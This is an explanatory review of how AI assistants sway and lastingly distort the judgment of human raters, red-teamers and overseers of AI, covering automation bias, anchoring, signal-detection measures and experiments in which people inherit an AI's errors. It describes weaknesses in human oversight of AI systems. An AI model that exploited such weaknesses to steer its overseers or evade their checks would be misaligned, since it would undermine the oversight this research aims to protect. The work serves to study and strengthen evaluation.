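# Lasting distortion of human evaluators' judgment after working with AI assistants

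## Human evaluators of AI, and what counts as a lasting distortion

Human evaluators of AI help to train, test or supervise AI systems with their judgments. They compare a chatbot's answers, try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, or approve the work of a system already in use. Much of what they check is now too long or difficult for one person, so many evaluators have an AI assistant that offers verdicts, critiques, evidence or suggestions. People sometimes adopt an assistant's mistakes, and the distortion is lasting if the error stays in their own judgment after the assistant is gone. The most direct experiments on this use simulated diagnosis and perception tasks, not evaluators' daily work, so most conclusions about evaluators are inferences.

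### Raters, red-teamers and overseers

A rater scores, compares or labels model outputs. Typically the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, often on a graded scale. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers commonly reduce the rating to a binary choice, A or B, called a preference label. The preferred answer may still be wrong, because the rater only has to judge it better than the other one.

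Preference labels are the raw material of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, divide it into three stages:

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on selected pairs of prompts and responses, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing the text.
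2. Raters compare outputs, and developers use the labels to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score for how much people would prefer it (usually by way of a formula called the Bradley-Terry model).
3. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the version that came out of stage one.

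In the last stage of RLHF, the reward model scores responses in place of the raters, so a habit in their labels can affect the scores of responses that no rater ever read. RLHF is now only one part of what developers do to a model after pretraining. Lambert lists it alongside reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and assigns it to style and preferences that are hard to quantify, where no answer key exists to expose a rater's mistake.

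A red-teamer searches for inputs that make a model fail or do harm. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes people who write hostile prompts by hand, AI models that generate such prompts and sometimes grade the results, and mixtures of the two. Human red-teamers usually record the prompt, the model's output, a category, a risk level and notes on how they chose that level. In one campaign, red-teamers found that GPT-4o's speech mode occasionally imitated the user's voice. An AI assistant could influence where red-teamers look or how bad they judge a result to be.

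An overseer reviews, approves or audits the work of a deployed system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the job as monitoring and intervening. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is an overseer, and so is a designer who watches the same tool for a slow decline in performance over many cases. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, partly to catch what technical safeguards miss. Gaube and colleagues also warn that bad arrangements make overseers responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

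### Why evaluators get assistants

One reason is that coding systems quickly produce more code than people can review thoroughly, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). By October 2025, OpenAI's automated reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company.

The other reason to give evaluators AI help is that the work is difficult. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid online raters to judge whether sentences from Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. Working alone, the raters were right 75.1% of the time on average, while an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time on the same 1,918 sentences. Given that gap, it seems wasteful not to show raters the AI's findings.

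An AI assistant can give an evaluator several kinds of help. A verdict is the assistant's own answer, such as accurate or inaccurate, approve or reject. A confidence score is a numerical estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. An explanation gives reasons, a critique points to a particular fault, and evidence consists of search results or quotations that the evaluator still has to weigh. Jain and colleagues built an assistant whose output they could show in parts, from search results alone up to reasoning, verdict and confidence together. They also tried a debate format that showed two opposing cases side by side. OpenAI's code reviewer gives its critiques as comments, and the programmer decides what to do about them.

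These forms differ in how much judging they leave to the person. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk even for critiques, since a team may come to treat the absence of comments as a guarantee. In experiments, over-reliance is defined more narrowly as doing worse with an assistant than without it on the cases where the assistant is wrong.

### Errors that average out, and errors that do not

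Raters often disagree, and much of the disagreement is harmless. Errors caused by misreading or tiredness are often random, so they point in different directions and tend to cancel out. If five raters each have an independent 20% chance of choosing the worse of two answers, their majority vote is wrong only about 6% of the time. Jain and colleagues found a smaller gain in practice, with majority voting raising human accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%.

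Systematic error, by contrast, can grow as raters are added. Suppose that on one kind of question, say where the worse answer is also the longer one, each rater has a 60% chance of choosing wrongly. The majority of five then errs about 68% of the time, and adding more raters raises that rate further. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a persistent shift in one direction can survive aggregation even when every rater's state is independent of the others'. Their paper offers a hypothesis about raters under stress, without data, but the argument holds for any cause that biases many raters in the same direction.

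As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as "high-noise and low-bias" and preference data from AI models as low-noise and high-bias. He estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent, and notes that companies still treat human data as a major advantage. If hundreds of raters consult the same assistant, their labels might take on its bias but still be counted as human data. This is an inference from the rule of thumb, not a finding. Lambert also lists as an open question whether labelling preferences repeatedly shifts the labeller's own preferences, with or without an assistant.

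### Sensitivity and criterion

A percentage of correct answers can hide a systematic error. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, splits performance into sensitivity, which is how well a person tells two kinds of case apart, and the criterion, which is how much evidence the person requires before saying "yes". *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to language models that judge other models. It describes sensitivity as how far apart flawed and sound work appear to the judge, and the criterion as where the judge draws the line between them.

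Take an overseer who must say "yes, faulty" or "no, sound" to a series of code changes. The hit rate H is the share of faulty changes that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound changes flagged by mistake. The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The formulas, in the form that Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use, are:

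d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)]

A larger d' means better discrimination. A positive c means reluctance to say "yes", and a negative c means readiness to say it. Now let the same overseer judge 100 faulty and 100 sound changes on two occasions:

| | First occasion | Second occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes flagged | 84 of 100 | 69 of 100 |
| Sound changes flagged | 16 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
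| z(H) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| z(F) | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| d' | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| c | 0 | 0.5 |

The overseer can still tell good code from bad as well as before, but now has a higher threshold for flagging code as faulty. Missed faults have therefore nearly doubled, from 16 to 31, while overall accuracy has fallen only from 84% to 81%. If only one change in ten were faulty, which is more realistic, the same shift would *raise* accuracy from 84% to about 91%, because the overseer now wrongly flags so few of the many sound changes.

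So a moved criterion is not a mistake in itself. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the threshold with the highest expected value. In the overseer's case, the evidence should be β* times likelier to come from a faulty change than from a sound one before the overseer flags it, where

β* = (share sound ÷ share faulty) × (value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a catch + cost of a miss)

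If one change in ten is faulty and the stakes are equal for faulty and sound changes, β* is 9, so the evaluator should require strong evidence before calling a change faulty. If the stakes are nine times as high for faulty changes, β* falls to 1, which corresponds to c = 0. A criterion shift distorts judgment when neither the mix of cases nor the stakes justify it, for instance when the evaluator has picked up an assistant's tendency to approve changes.

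Benk and Miller measured this kind of shift while advice was on the screen. Their 290 participants judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, some unaided and others with help from GPT-4 output that the experimenters had set to be right 70% of the time. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion (c) did. People who saw a recommendation said "yes" on less evidence than the unaided group (c lower by 0.19), and people who saw a recommendation with an explanation shifted further (0.34). Those given tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation stayed close to the unaided group. Benk and Miller report no later phase without the assistant, so the result doesn't show whether the shift would have lasted.

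The formulas can fail on small tests. An evaluator who catches ten faults out of ten has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the hits and 1 to the cases, giving 10.5 ÷ 11, or about 0.95. A test made up entirely of faulty items is worse because it yields no false-alarm rate, so a person may score well either by seeing the faults or by calling everything faulty.

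### What makes an effect lasting

Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, define what remains after working with AI as a contrast between two histories. For an evaluator's unaided judgment, meaning judgment with no assistant output in view, it comes to this:

lasting effect at time τ = judgment at τ after working with the assistant − judgment at τ after working without it

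We measure the time τ from the end of the help. No one can both receive the help and go without it, so experimenters compare the averages of two groups, ideally with people assigned to them at random.

This definition excludes the evidence most easily mistaken for lasting distortion, which is a drop in accuracy when raters stop using the assistant. Suppose a rater is right 75% of the time alone, 88% with an assistant, and 75% again after the assistant is removed. The 13-point drop measures only what the assistant was contributing. Similarly, people do sums more slowly without a calculator, but that alone doesn't show that the calculator harmed their arithmetic.

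A rater's return to the starting level doesn't settle the matter either. If comparable raters who never had the assistant have meanwhile reached 80% through practice, the lasting effect is minus five points, which is the learning the rater missed. Practice effects of that size do occur. In the study by Jain and colleagues, unaided raters from the same pool rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and third waves of the experiment. A simple before-and-after comparison could not have separated that improvement from the effect of an assistant.

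The comparison group also keeps changing after the help ends. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which an AI dialogue corrected people's misconceptions about psychology. On a 100-point scale of belief, the gap between these people and a group who had a neutral chat with an AI shrank by about 16 points over two months. Only about 6 of those points came from the correction wearing off, as corrected people drifted back toward their misconceptions. The other 10 or so came from the neutral group, whose misconceptions weakened without any correction. A claim that an effect "lasted" or "faded" therefore needs a comparison group and a stated time since the help ended, because a test minutes afterward can't replace one two months later.

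### Four changes that are easy to confuse

An assistant that checks references for raters might be good at spotting misquotations and wrong dates but always miss sources that a model has invented. If a rater sees the assistant's tick and passes an invented source, the visible advice has swayed the rater through automation bias (giving automated advice too much weight and checking other evidence too little) or anchoring (the pull of an answer seen first). This effect may disappear when the rater no longer sees the tick.

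If the rater still accepts invented sources after they stop using the assistant, but catches misquotations as well as before, they have inherited the assistant's bias. There is some experimental support for inherited bias. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite a study in which medical students repeated a simulated AI's characteristic error in 26% of the critical cases they later judged alone, compared with 1% for students who had trained without it.

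Raters who lose skill should get worse at finding the faults the assistant caught well, such as misquotations and wrong dates, because they have stopped practising on them. Copied errors instead appear on the kinds of fault the assistant handled badly. A test that combines all kinds of fault into one score may therefore confuse the two effects or miss both.

Working with an assistant may also leave a rater's unaided judgment intact but make the rater trust the assistant more next time. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats this general readiness to accept advice, whatever its quality, as a separate criterion from the ability to tell good advice from bad. Greater readiness improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can worsen them when it is less accurate. A test of unaided judgment will not detect this change, because it appears only when the rater uses the assistant again.

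## How advice sways a judgment while it is visible: automation bias and anchoring

An assistant's mistake must affect a person's judgment before it can have a lasting effect. Psychologists have studied this initial influence for decades, mostly as automation bias, in which people check the advice too little, and anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their own answer toward it. A rater who accepts an assistant's wrong verdict may be showing either or both.

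### Automation bias in the cockpit

Research on automation bias began in aviation. By the 1990s, airliners had computers that planned fuel-efficient routes, navigated and detected faults. The industry had introduced them largely to reduce human error, but the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka suspected that the computers also made new errors possible. Their 1998 paper with colleagues, *Automation Bias*, defined the problem as using automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They tested airline pilots in flight scenarios with opportunities for two kinds of error.

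An omission error is missing a problem because the machine didn't report it. For example, someone overseeing a coding system might pass a bug that the automated reviewer didn't flag. A commission error is following a machine's wrong instruction, either without checking it or despite signs that it is wrong. The overseer would make this error by changing sound code that the reviewer had wrongly flagged.

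*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this line of work, describes an experiment that compared people with and without an automated aid on the same events. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges for 100 events that required a button press. Half of them had an aid that announced the events and gave instructions. It failed to announce six events, and six other times it gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or the map. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

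Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they did better overall, getting about 89 out of 100 responses correct, compared with 84 for the unaided group. A manager who looked only at the total would have correctly concluded that the aid was worth having, but would not have seen that it made people more than ten times as likely to miss events it failed to announce.

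### Effort, authority and responsibility

The simplest explanation is that relying on the aid saves effort. Checking a gauge takes attention, and the check is rarely useful if the aid is nearly always right. Skitka tried to find out whether people who follow a wrong instruction fail to look, or look and dismiss what they see. Seventy students read a scenario in which the flight computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. They had to choose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges. The average choice was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), and most students went with the more reliable source.

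Skitka concluded that commission errors arise because people don't look. But the scenario made looking unusually easy, because it showed both readings without any effort on the student's part. It also stated how reliable each one was, which is more than a rater usually knows about an assistant. Evidence that effort matters also comes from tasks closer to rating. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an annotation experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's errors less often when doing so took more work. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reviews research which found that automation bias occurs even when people have only one task, and that it grows as the machine's output becomes harder to verify.

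People sometimes follow an AI's advice even when they can see the evidence against it, which saved effort can't explain. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports two experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues. In one, an AI had labeled some patients with a fictitious disease as highly sensitive to a treatment and others as barely sensitive, although the treatment worked equally well in both groups. Doctors who saw the outcomes still judged it highly effective for the first group and only moderately effective for the second. In the other experiment, patients healed just as often without the treatment, and the doctors still made the mistake. The AI's labels seem to have changed how the doctors interpreted the results.

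People may treat any adviser in much the same way, so the machine's authority may not explain this effect. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and others, which *Source-Dependent Deference* also describes, people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried. Skitka's students underestimated their aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time.

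A third explanation is that people feel less responsible when they share a job with a machine. In Skitka's flight experiment, the students who made more errors of both kinds tended to agree that the aid let them "off-load responsibility". This is only a correlation, based on a questionnaire after the flights, and students who had made many errors may have been looking for an excuse. A follow-up experiment with 144 students tested whether a second person would catch what the first missed. Pairs made as many omission and commission errors as people working alone. A reminder to verify, displayed with every instruction, didn't help. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omissions.

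### Wrong AI advice in clinical trials

Most of the recent experiments are in medicine, because experimenters there can plant an error in the advice on a case whose correct diagnosis they know. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using and criticising AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group was offered unaltered recommendations, and the other was offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians offered the altered recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others,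 a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. For the leading diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18 points.

The trial shows that planted errors in AI advice affect final diagnoses even when trained physicians are free to ignore it. It doesn't show that these physicians did worse than they would have with no AI, because the comparison group received good advice. Some of the 14-point gap may exist because that advice helped the comparison group.

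*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

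To measure the harm from wrong advice, we need to know how often people would have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) estimated this with thirteen Spanish family doctors, who held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A diagnostic AI listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only about half of them, chosen at random. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see the suggestion and in 38.8% if they couldn't.

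So more than two thirds of the apparent copying might have happened anyway, since a case that misleads an AI often misleads a doctor too. The remaining 17 points could be a real effect of the advice or chance (p = 0.09). In the same trial, doctors included the correct diagnosis in a list of up to three in 62.3% of consultations without the AI visible and 74.6% with it. The unaided doctors had no reference works to consult, which makes the AI look somewhat more helpful, and the authors' listed affiliations include the company that makes it.

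Experience offers some protection against automation bias. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with an AI's markings and once without. In half the scans, the AI's markings included a harmless vessel. The three least experienced readers rated these vessels as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The three most experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions. The least experienced readers also gained most from the AI, finding all the real aneurysms with it and only 69% without it.

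Every group read faster with the AI, by about 24% on average. The novices' faster reading looks like the reduced checking that defines automation bias, but it is weak evidence of carelessness, because the most experienced readers saved nearly as large a share of their time and were not misled. Two radiologists also said they would feel obliged to follow up a marked vessel for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Similarly, an overseer who escalates every alert for fear of blame would look biased in the records, even without believing the alerts.

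A lack of advice can also mislead people. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians who always received an AI's prediction with clinicians whose AI withheld its prediction when it was uncertain. Withholding limited the damage from wrong advice but led to more missed cases. Perhaps the clinicians took the absence of advice as a sign that nothing was wrong, as Skitka's students seem to have done.

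People are poor judges of whether advice has helped them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, asked 185 medical students to rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they noticed that their answers had changed, but apparently not whether they had improved. Asking raters whether an assistant has misled them is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

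It is unclear how far these results apply to evaluators. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did something close to their real work, although the radiologists in the mammogram experiment show that experts can be biased too. If low stakes and hurried work make the bias stronger, crowdworkers who label AI outputs by the thousand may be more exposed than physicians are, but clinical trials can't settle whether this is so.

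People also often trust AI advice too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave AI advice to West Point cadets and members of the public after they had made their own first identification. Participants switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. In both samples, they rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice.

### Anchoring

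Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the standard demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune, numbered from 0 to 100, in front of each participant and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number where it stopped, which was always 10 or 65. The participant then estimated the percentage. Although the number plainly had no bearing on the question, people who had seen 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and people who had seen 65 gave a median of 45%.

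The anchoring index expresses the size of the pull:

anchoring index = (average estimate after the high anchor − average estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

The average may be a mean or a median. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means estimates moved as far as the anchors did. For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36. In a hypothetical example, two groups of raters score the same chatbot answer for quality from 0 to 100. One group first sees an assistant's score of 80 and gives a mean score of 66. The other first sees a score of 40 and gives a mean score of 52. The index is (66 − 52) ÷ (80 − 40), or 0.35.

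The two results are nearly equal in size but should be interpreted differently. Any movement towards a random number is an error, because the number carries no information, but a sensible rater should move somewhat towards an assistant's score, which normally carries some. The index shows how far raters moved, but we can't tell whether they moved too far without knowing how accurate the assistant is.

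Psychologists disagree about why anchoring happens. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, see that it is wrong, move away from it and stop too soon, perhaps at the first value that seems plausible. Someone who finds anything between 25% and 45% plausible will stop near 45% if the anchor is 65, and near 25% if it is 10. If this is right, hurry and distraction should make anchoring worse, because adjusting takes effort.

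Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed in the 1990s that the anchor changes what people call to mind. To decide whether the figure is above or below 65%, a person briefly considers that it might be about 65% and thinks of facts that would fit, such as the large number of countries on the map of Africa. Those facts are then the easiest to recall when the person gives an estimate. In support of this, comparing an object's height with an anchor affects later estimates of its height more than estimates of its width. If the number alone caused the effect, it should affect both estimates equally, whereas recalled facts about height are mainly relevant to height.

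Both processes may be real. Adjustment seems to best describe how people use a starting point they thought of themselves and know to be wrong, while selective recall fits anchors that come from someone else, such as an assistant's score. The difference could matter after the assistant is gone, because too little adjustment affects one answer at a time, but a rater who has thought of reasons why an answer deserves an 80 may keep those reasons in mind. This is a conjecture from the theory, and how long an anchor's effect lasts is an empirical question.

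### The weight of advice

When people give an estimate, receive advice and then revise, researchers can measure the influence on each single judgment:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a rater first scores an answer at 40 and then sees the assistant's score of 80. If the rater settles on 60, the weight given to the advice is (60 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40), or 0.5. The weight is 0 if the rater stays at 40 and 1 if the rater adopts 80. If the rater reacts against the advice and drops to 30, the weight is −0.25.

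According to benchmarks collected in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice from others. The paper also cites a study of cancer risk in which general practitioners moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate.

The formula is unreliable when the advice is close to the initial estimate. If the two are equal, it requires division by zero. If the rater starts at 78, sees 80 and ends at 82, the weight is 2, although the estimate has barely changed. Researchers often cut such values back to the range from 0 to 1, but Rosbach and colleagues point out that this can hide the true size of the effect.

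A more serious limitation for the study of evaluators is that the formula needs an initial estimate, which is missing when an assistant shows its verdict together with the item, as many do. A rater who sees 80 and answers 60 may have moved halfway from 40, or may have thought 60 all along and ignored the advice. Researchers can substitute the average score of comparable unaided raters, or vary the advice at random between groups and use the anchoring index, but both methods measure the influence on a group, not on each person. Asking everyone for a first answer would supply the missing estimate, but people who have committed themselves may be harder to sway, which is why some propose this step as a remedy. The measured weight might then be too low for raters who work without it.

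Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring and automation bias in the same people. Twenty-eight pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with an AI's prediction on the screen. In a statistical model of the second estimates, the person's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44. The AI's prediction had less influence when it was poor, but it still had some. On average, the AI made people's estimates more accurate.

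Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias by counting how often experts changed a correct judgment to match wrong AI advice. A certain kind of DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate was wrong if it fell on the wrong side of that threshold. Of 560 assisted estimates, 67 crossed the threshold to agree with the AI. The AI was right in 29 of those cases and wrong in 38, so the rate of automation bias was about 7% of all assisted estimates. An earlier review had found rates between 6% and 11% in other medical specialties. The 7% figure would be higher if it were calculated only from cases where the AI was wrong and the expert had been right, because only in those cases could bad advice overturn a correct judgment.

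Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. Time pressure didn't change how often people abandoned a correct judgment (19 times out of 280, with or without it). But it raised the weight people gave the AI's advice from 0.41 to 0.48, and when the AI misled people, their average distance from the truth grew from 19 to 28 percentage points. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

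These weights probably overstate the AI's influence. No group estimated the images a second time without the AI, and people who repeat a difficult estimate two weeks later rarely give the same number, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. The expert and the AI also base their estimates on the same tissue, so an expert's second estimate would tend to resemble the AI's prediction even if the expert never saw it. The model would count part of that resemblance as advice taken. Rosbach and colleagues warn that such weights are hard to interpret when the person and the adviser share information.

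### Less checking or a shifted start

Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring as one facet of automation bias and use a single measure of reliance for both. That may be good enough for predicting errors, but it isn't for preventing them, because the two kinds of error need different remedies. A rater who doesn't check the assistant's work needs a reason or an opportunity to do so, which won't be enough for a rater who checks everything and still ends up too close to the assistant's score.

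Skitka's omission errors are the best evidence that reduced checking can occur without anchoring. When the aid failed to announce an event, there was no number or instruction on the screen to anchor on, unless silence counts as the answer "nothing to report". The wheel-of-fortune experiment is the best evidence that anchoring can occur without reduced checking, because participants had no reason to trust the wheel's number and no other source to neglect. Most assistants involve both effects, since they give an answer worth believing and also make checking feel unnecessary.

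An experiment could separate automation bias from anchoring by varying how much raters must check and where the number they see comes from. Raters would score the risk of a code change from 0 to 100, with five test reports available. Some would have to open all five before answering, while others could open as many as they liked. Some would see no number first, some would see the number 70 and be told that a computer drew it at random, and some would see 70 presented as the assistant's score. The results below are invented to show how to interpret such an experiment.

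| What the rater sees first | Reports opened | Mean risk score |
|---|---|---|
| No number | All five, required | 30 |
| 70, described as random | All five, required | 36 |
| 70, as the assistant's score | All five, required | 46 |
| No number | Rater's choice | 31 |
| 70, as the assistant's score | Rater's choice | 54 |

Among people who have seen all the evidence, the random number raises the score from 30 to 36, an effect of anchoring alone. Calling the same number the assistant's score adds ten more points, which reflect belief in the assistant that may be justified. Letting raters choose how much to read adds eight points when they have the assistant's score (46 to 54) but only one when they have no number (30 to 31). The seven-point difference is due to the assistant's effect on checking, which a record of the reports that raters opened should confirm. If the records showed no difference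 in reading, there would have to be another explanation, such as raters reading the same reports less attentively.

### When relying on the assistant is reasonable

Someone who follows a usually correct adviser will sometimes follow it into error, but that alone doesn't make following it irrational. Jain and colleagues' raters were right 75.1% of the time when working alone, and the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. If their errors were independent, a rater and the AI would disagree on about 31% of sentences, and the AI would be right in 70% of those disagreements. A rater who knew nothing else about the case should therefore side with the AI.

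The same holds for numerical estimates. If a rater and an assistant are equally accurate and make independent errors, averaging their estimates reduces the typical error by about 30%. In that case, giving the assistant's estimate a weight of 0.44 is close to ideal, and moving the usual 30% of the way toward it is too little.

Advice can help on balance even when it is often wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a study of people interpreting X-ray images, found that accuracy rose by 13.4 points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. At those rates, people would gain on balance from any AI that was right more than about 26% of the time. Students gained 13.0 points from correct feedback but lost 9.6 from incorrect feedback, so the AI would have to be right more than about 42% of the time to help them. These thresholds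 assume that people would react the same way to a much worse AI, which they might not.

The argument fails when the assistant's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on the case at hand. If the reference checker that misses invented sources is right on only 20% of them, and the rater alone would be right on 75%, then the checker is right about 8% of the time when the two disagree about such a source. A rater who relies on the checker's good overall record will defer to it on these sources, where deferring does the most harm. Raters can avoid this only if they know what kind of error to expect, which they can't learn from a single accuracy figure.

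The purpose of the judgment also matters. A patient wants the right diagnosis, whether it comes from the doctor or the machine, but developers who pay for human labels want information that the AI doesn't already supply. If the rater and the AI fact-checker work independently and agree, they are both wrong only about 4% of the time, so their agreement is useful evidence that the verdict is right. If the rater adopts the AI's verdict, they always agree, and they are wrong 12.3% of the time. Adopting the verdict makes the rater more accurate, but a majority vote among five such raters would correct none of the AI's mistakes.

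## Errors people keep making after the AI is removed

Removing an AI assistant may not stop raters from repeating its mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) ran three experiments in which people worked with a simulated AI that always got one kind of case wrong. In two of the experiments, people later worked alone, and some of them kept making the same error.

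### The tissue-sample task

Participants looked for an invented disease, Lindsay Syndrome, in simulated tissue samples. Each sample was a square of 2,500 randomly arranged dark and light cells. A sample was positive if most of its cells were dark and negative if most were light. (For half the participants, the colours were reversed.) The percentages of dark and light cells were 80/20, 70/30, 60/40, 40/60, 30/70 or 20/80. Everyone practised first, and the researchers excluded the few people who couldn't learn the rule or who got more than half of the main samples wrong.

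The "AI" was a set of labels that the researchers had written in advance. Each sample appeared together with a label above it reading "positive" or "negative". In the first two experiments, the labels were right on 50 of the 60 samples. The other ten were the 40/60 samples, which were labeled "positive" although most of their cells were light. None of these ten came up among the first ten samples, so people saw at least ten correct labels before a wrong one.

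In Experiment 1, 169 psychology students classified the 60 samples, and half of the students saw the labels. Students with the labels misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten 40/60 samples, compared with 0.69 for students without them. This is ordinary automation bias, since the advice was visible throughout. The AI's mistake was also easy to see, because people working alone seldom made it.

### The unaided phase

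In Experiment 2, 199 online participants classified the same 60 samples, then an added set of 25 for which no one saw labels. Five of the 25 were 40/60 samples, and five were a new 50/50 type with no right answer.

While the labels were visible, the AI group got 35% of the 40/60 samples wrong, compared with 6% for the comparison group. Once everyone worked alone, the error rates were 18% and 5%. The lasting effect was therefore 13 percentage points, a little under half the gap during the AI phase. The AI group also called an average of 2.91 of the five 50/50 samples positive, compared with 2.15 in the other group. Nobody had seen a label on a 50/50 sample, so the error had spread to a type of sample the AI had given no advice on.

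In Experiment 3, 197 people classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, in one order or the other. The AI was again wrong on every 40/60 sample, and there were ten of them in each half. A message on the screen made clear whether the AI was on or off. The error rates on the 40/60 samples were:

| | First 40 samples | Second 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, then alone | 37% (with AI) | 33% (alone) |
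| Alone first, then AI | 7% (alone) | 37% (with AI) |

Doing the task alone first did not protect people from the AI's mistake, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to. People who had just classified 40 samples almost perfectly began misclassifying the 40/60 samples as soon as the AI's labels appeared. In the second half of the session, people who no longer had the AI made nearly as many of these errors as people who were receiving its wrong advice.

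The lasting effect in Experiment 3 is 26 percentage points, the difference between the two groups' unaided figures (33% and 7%). The groups worked alone at different stages of the session, so practice or tiredness might explain some of the difference, but probably not much, because the comparison group in Experiment 2 hardly changed between its two phases.

Vicente and Matute report that errors did not fall significantly when the AI was removed in Experiment 3, but some of the error probably did disappear at once, as it had in Experiment 2. The drop between the last block of 40/60 samples with the AI and the first block without it had a p-value of 0.085 after a correction for the many comparisons in the analysis. Without the correction, it would be about 0.005.

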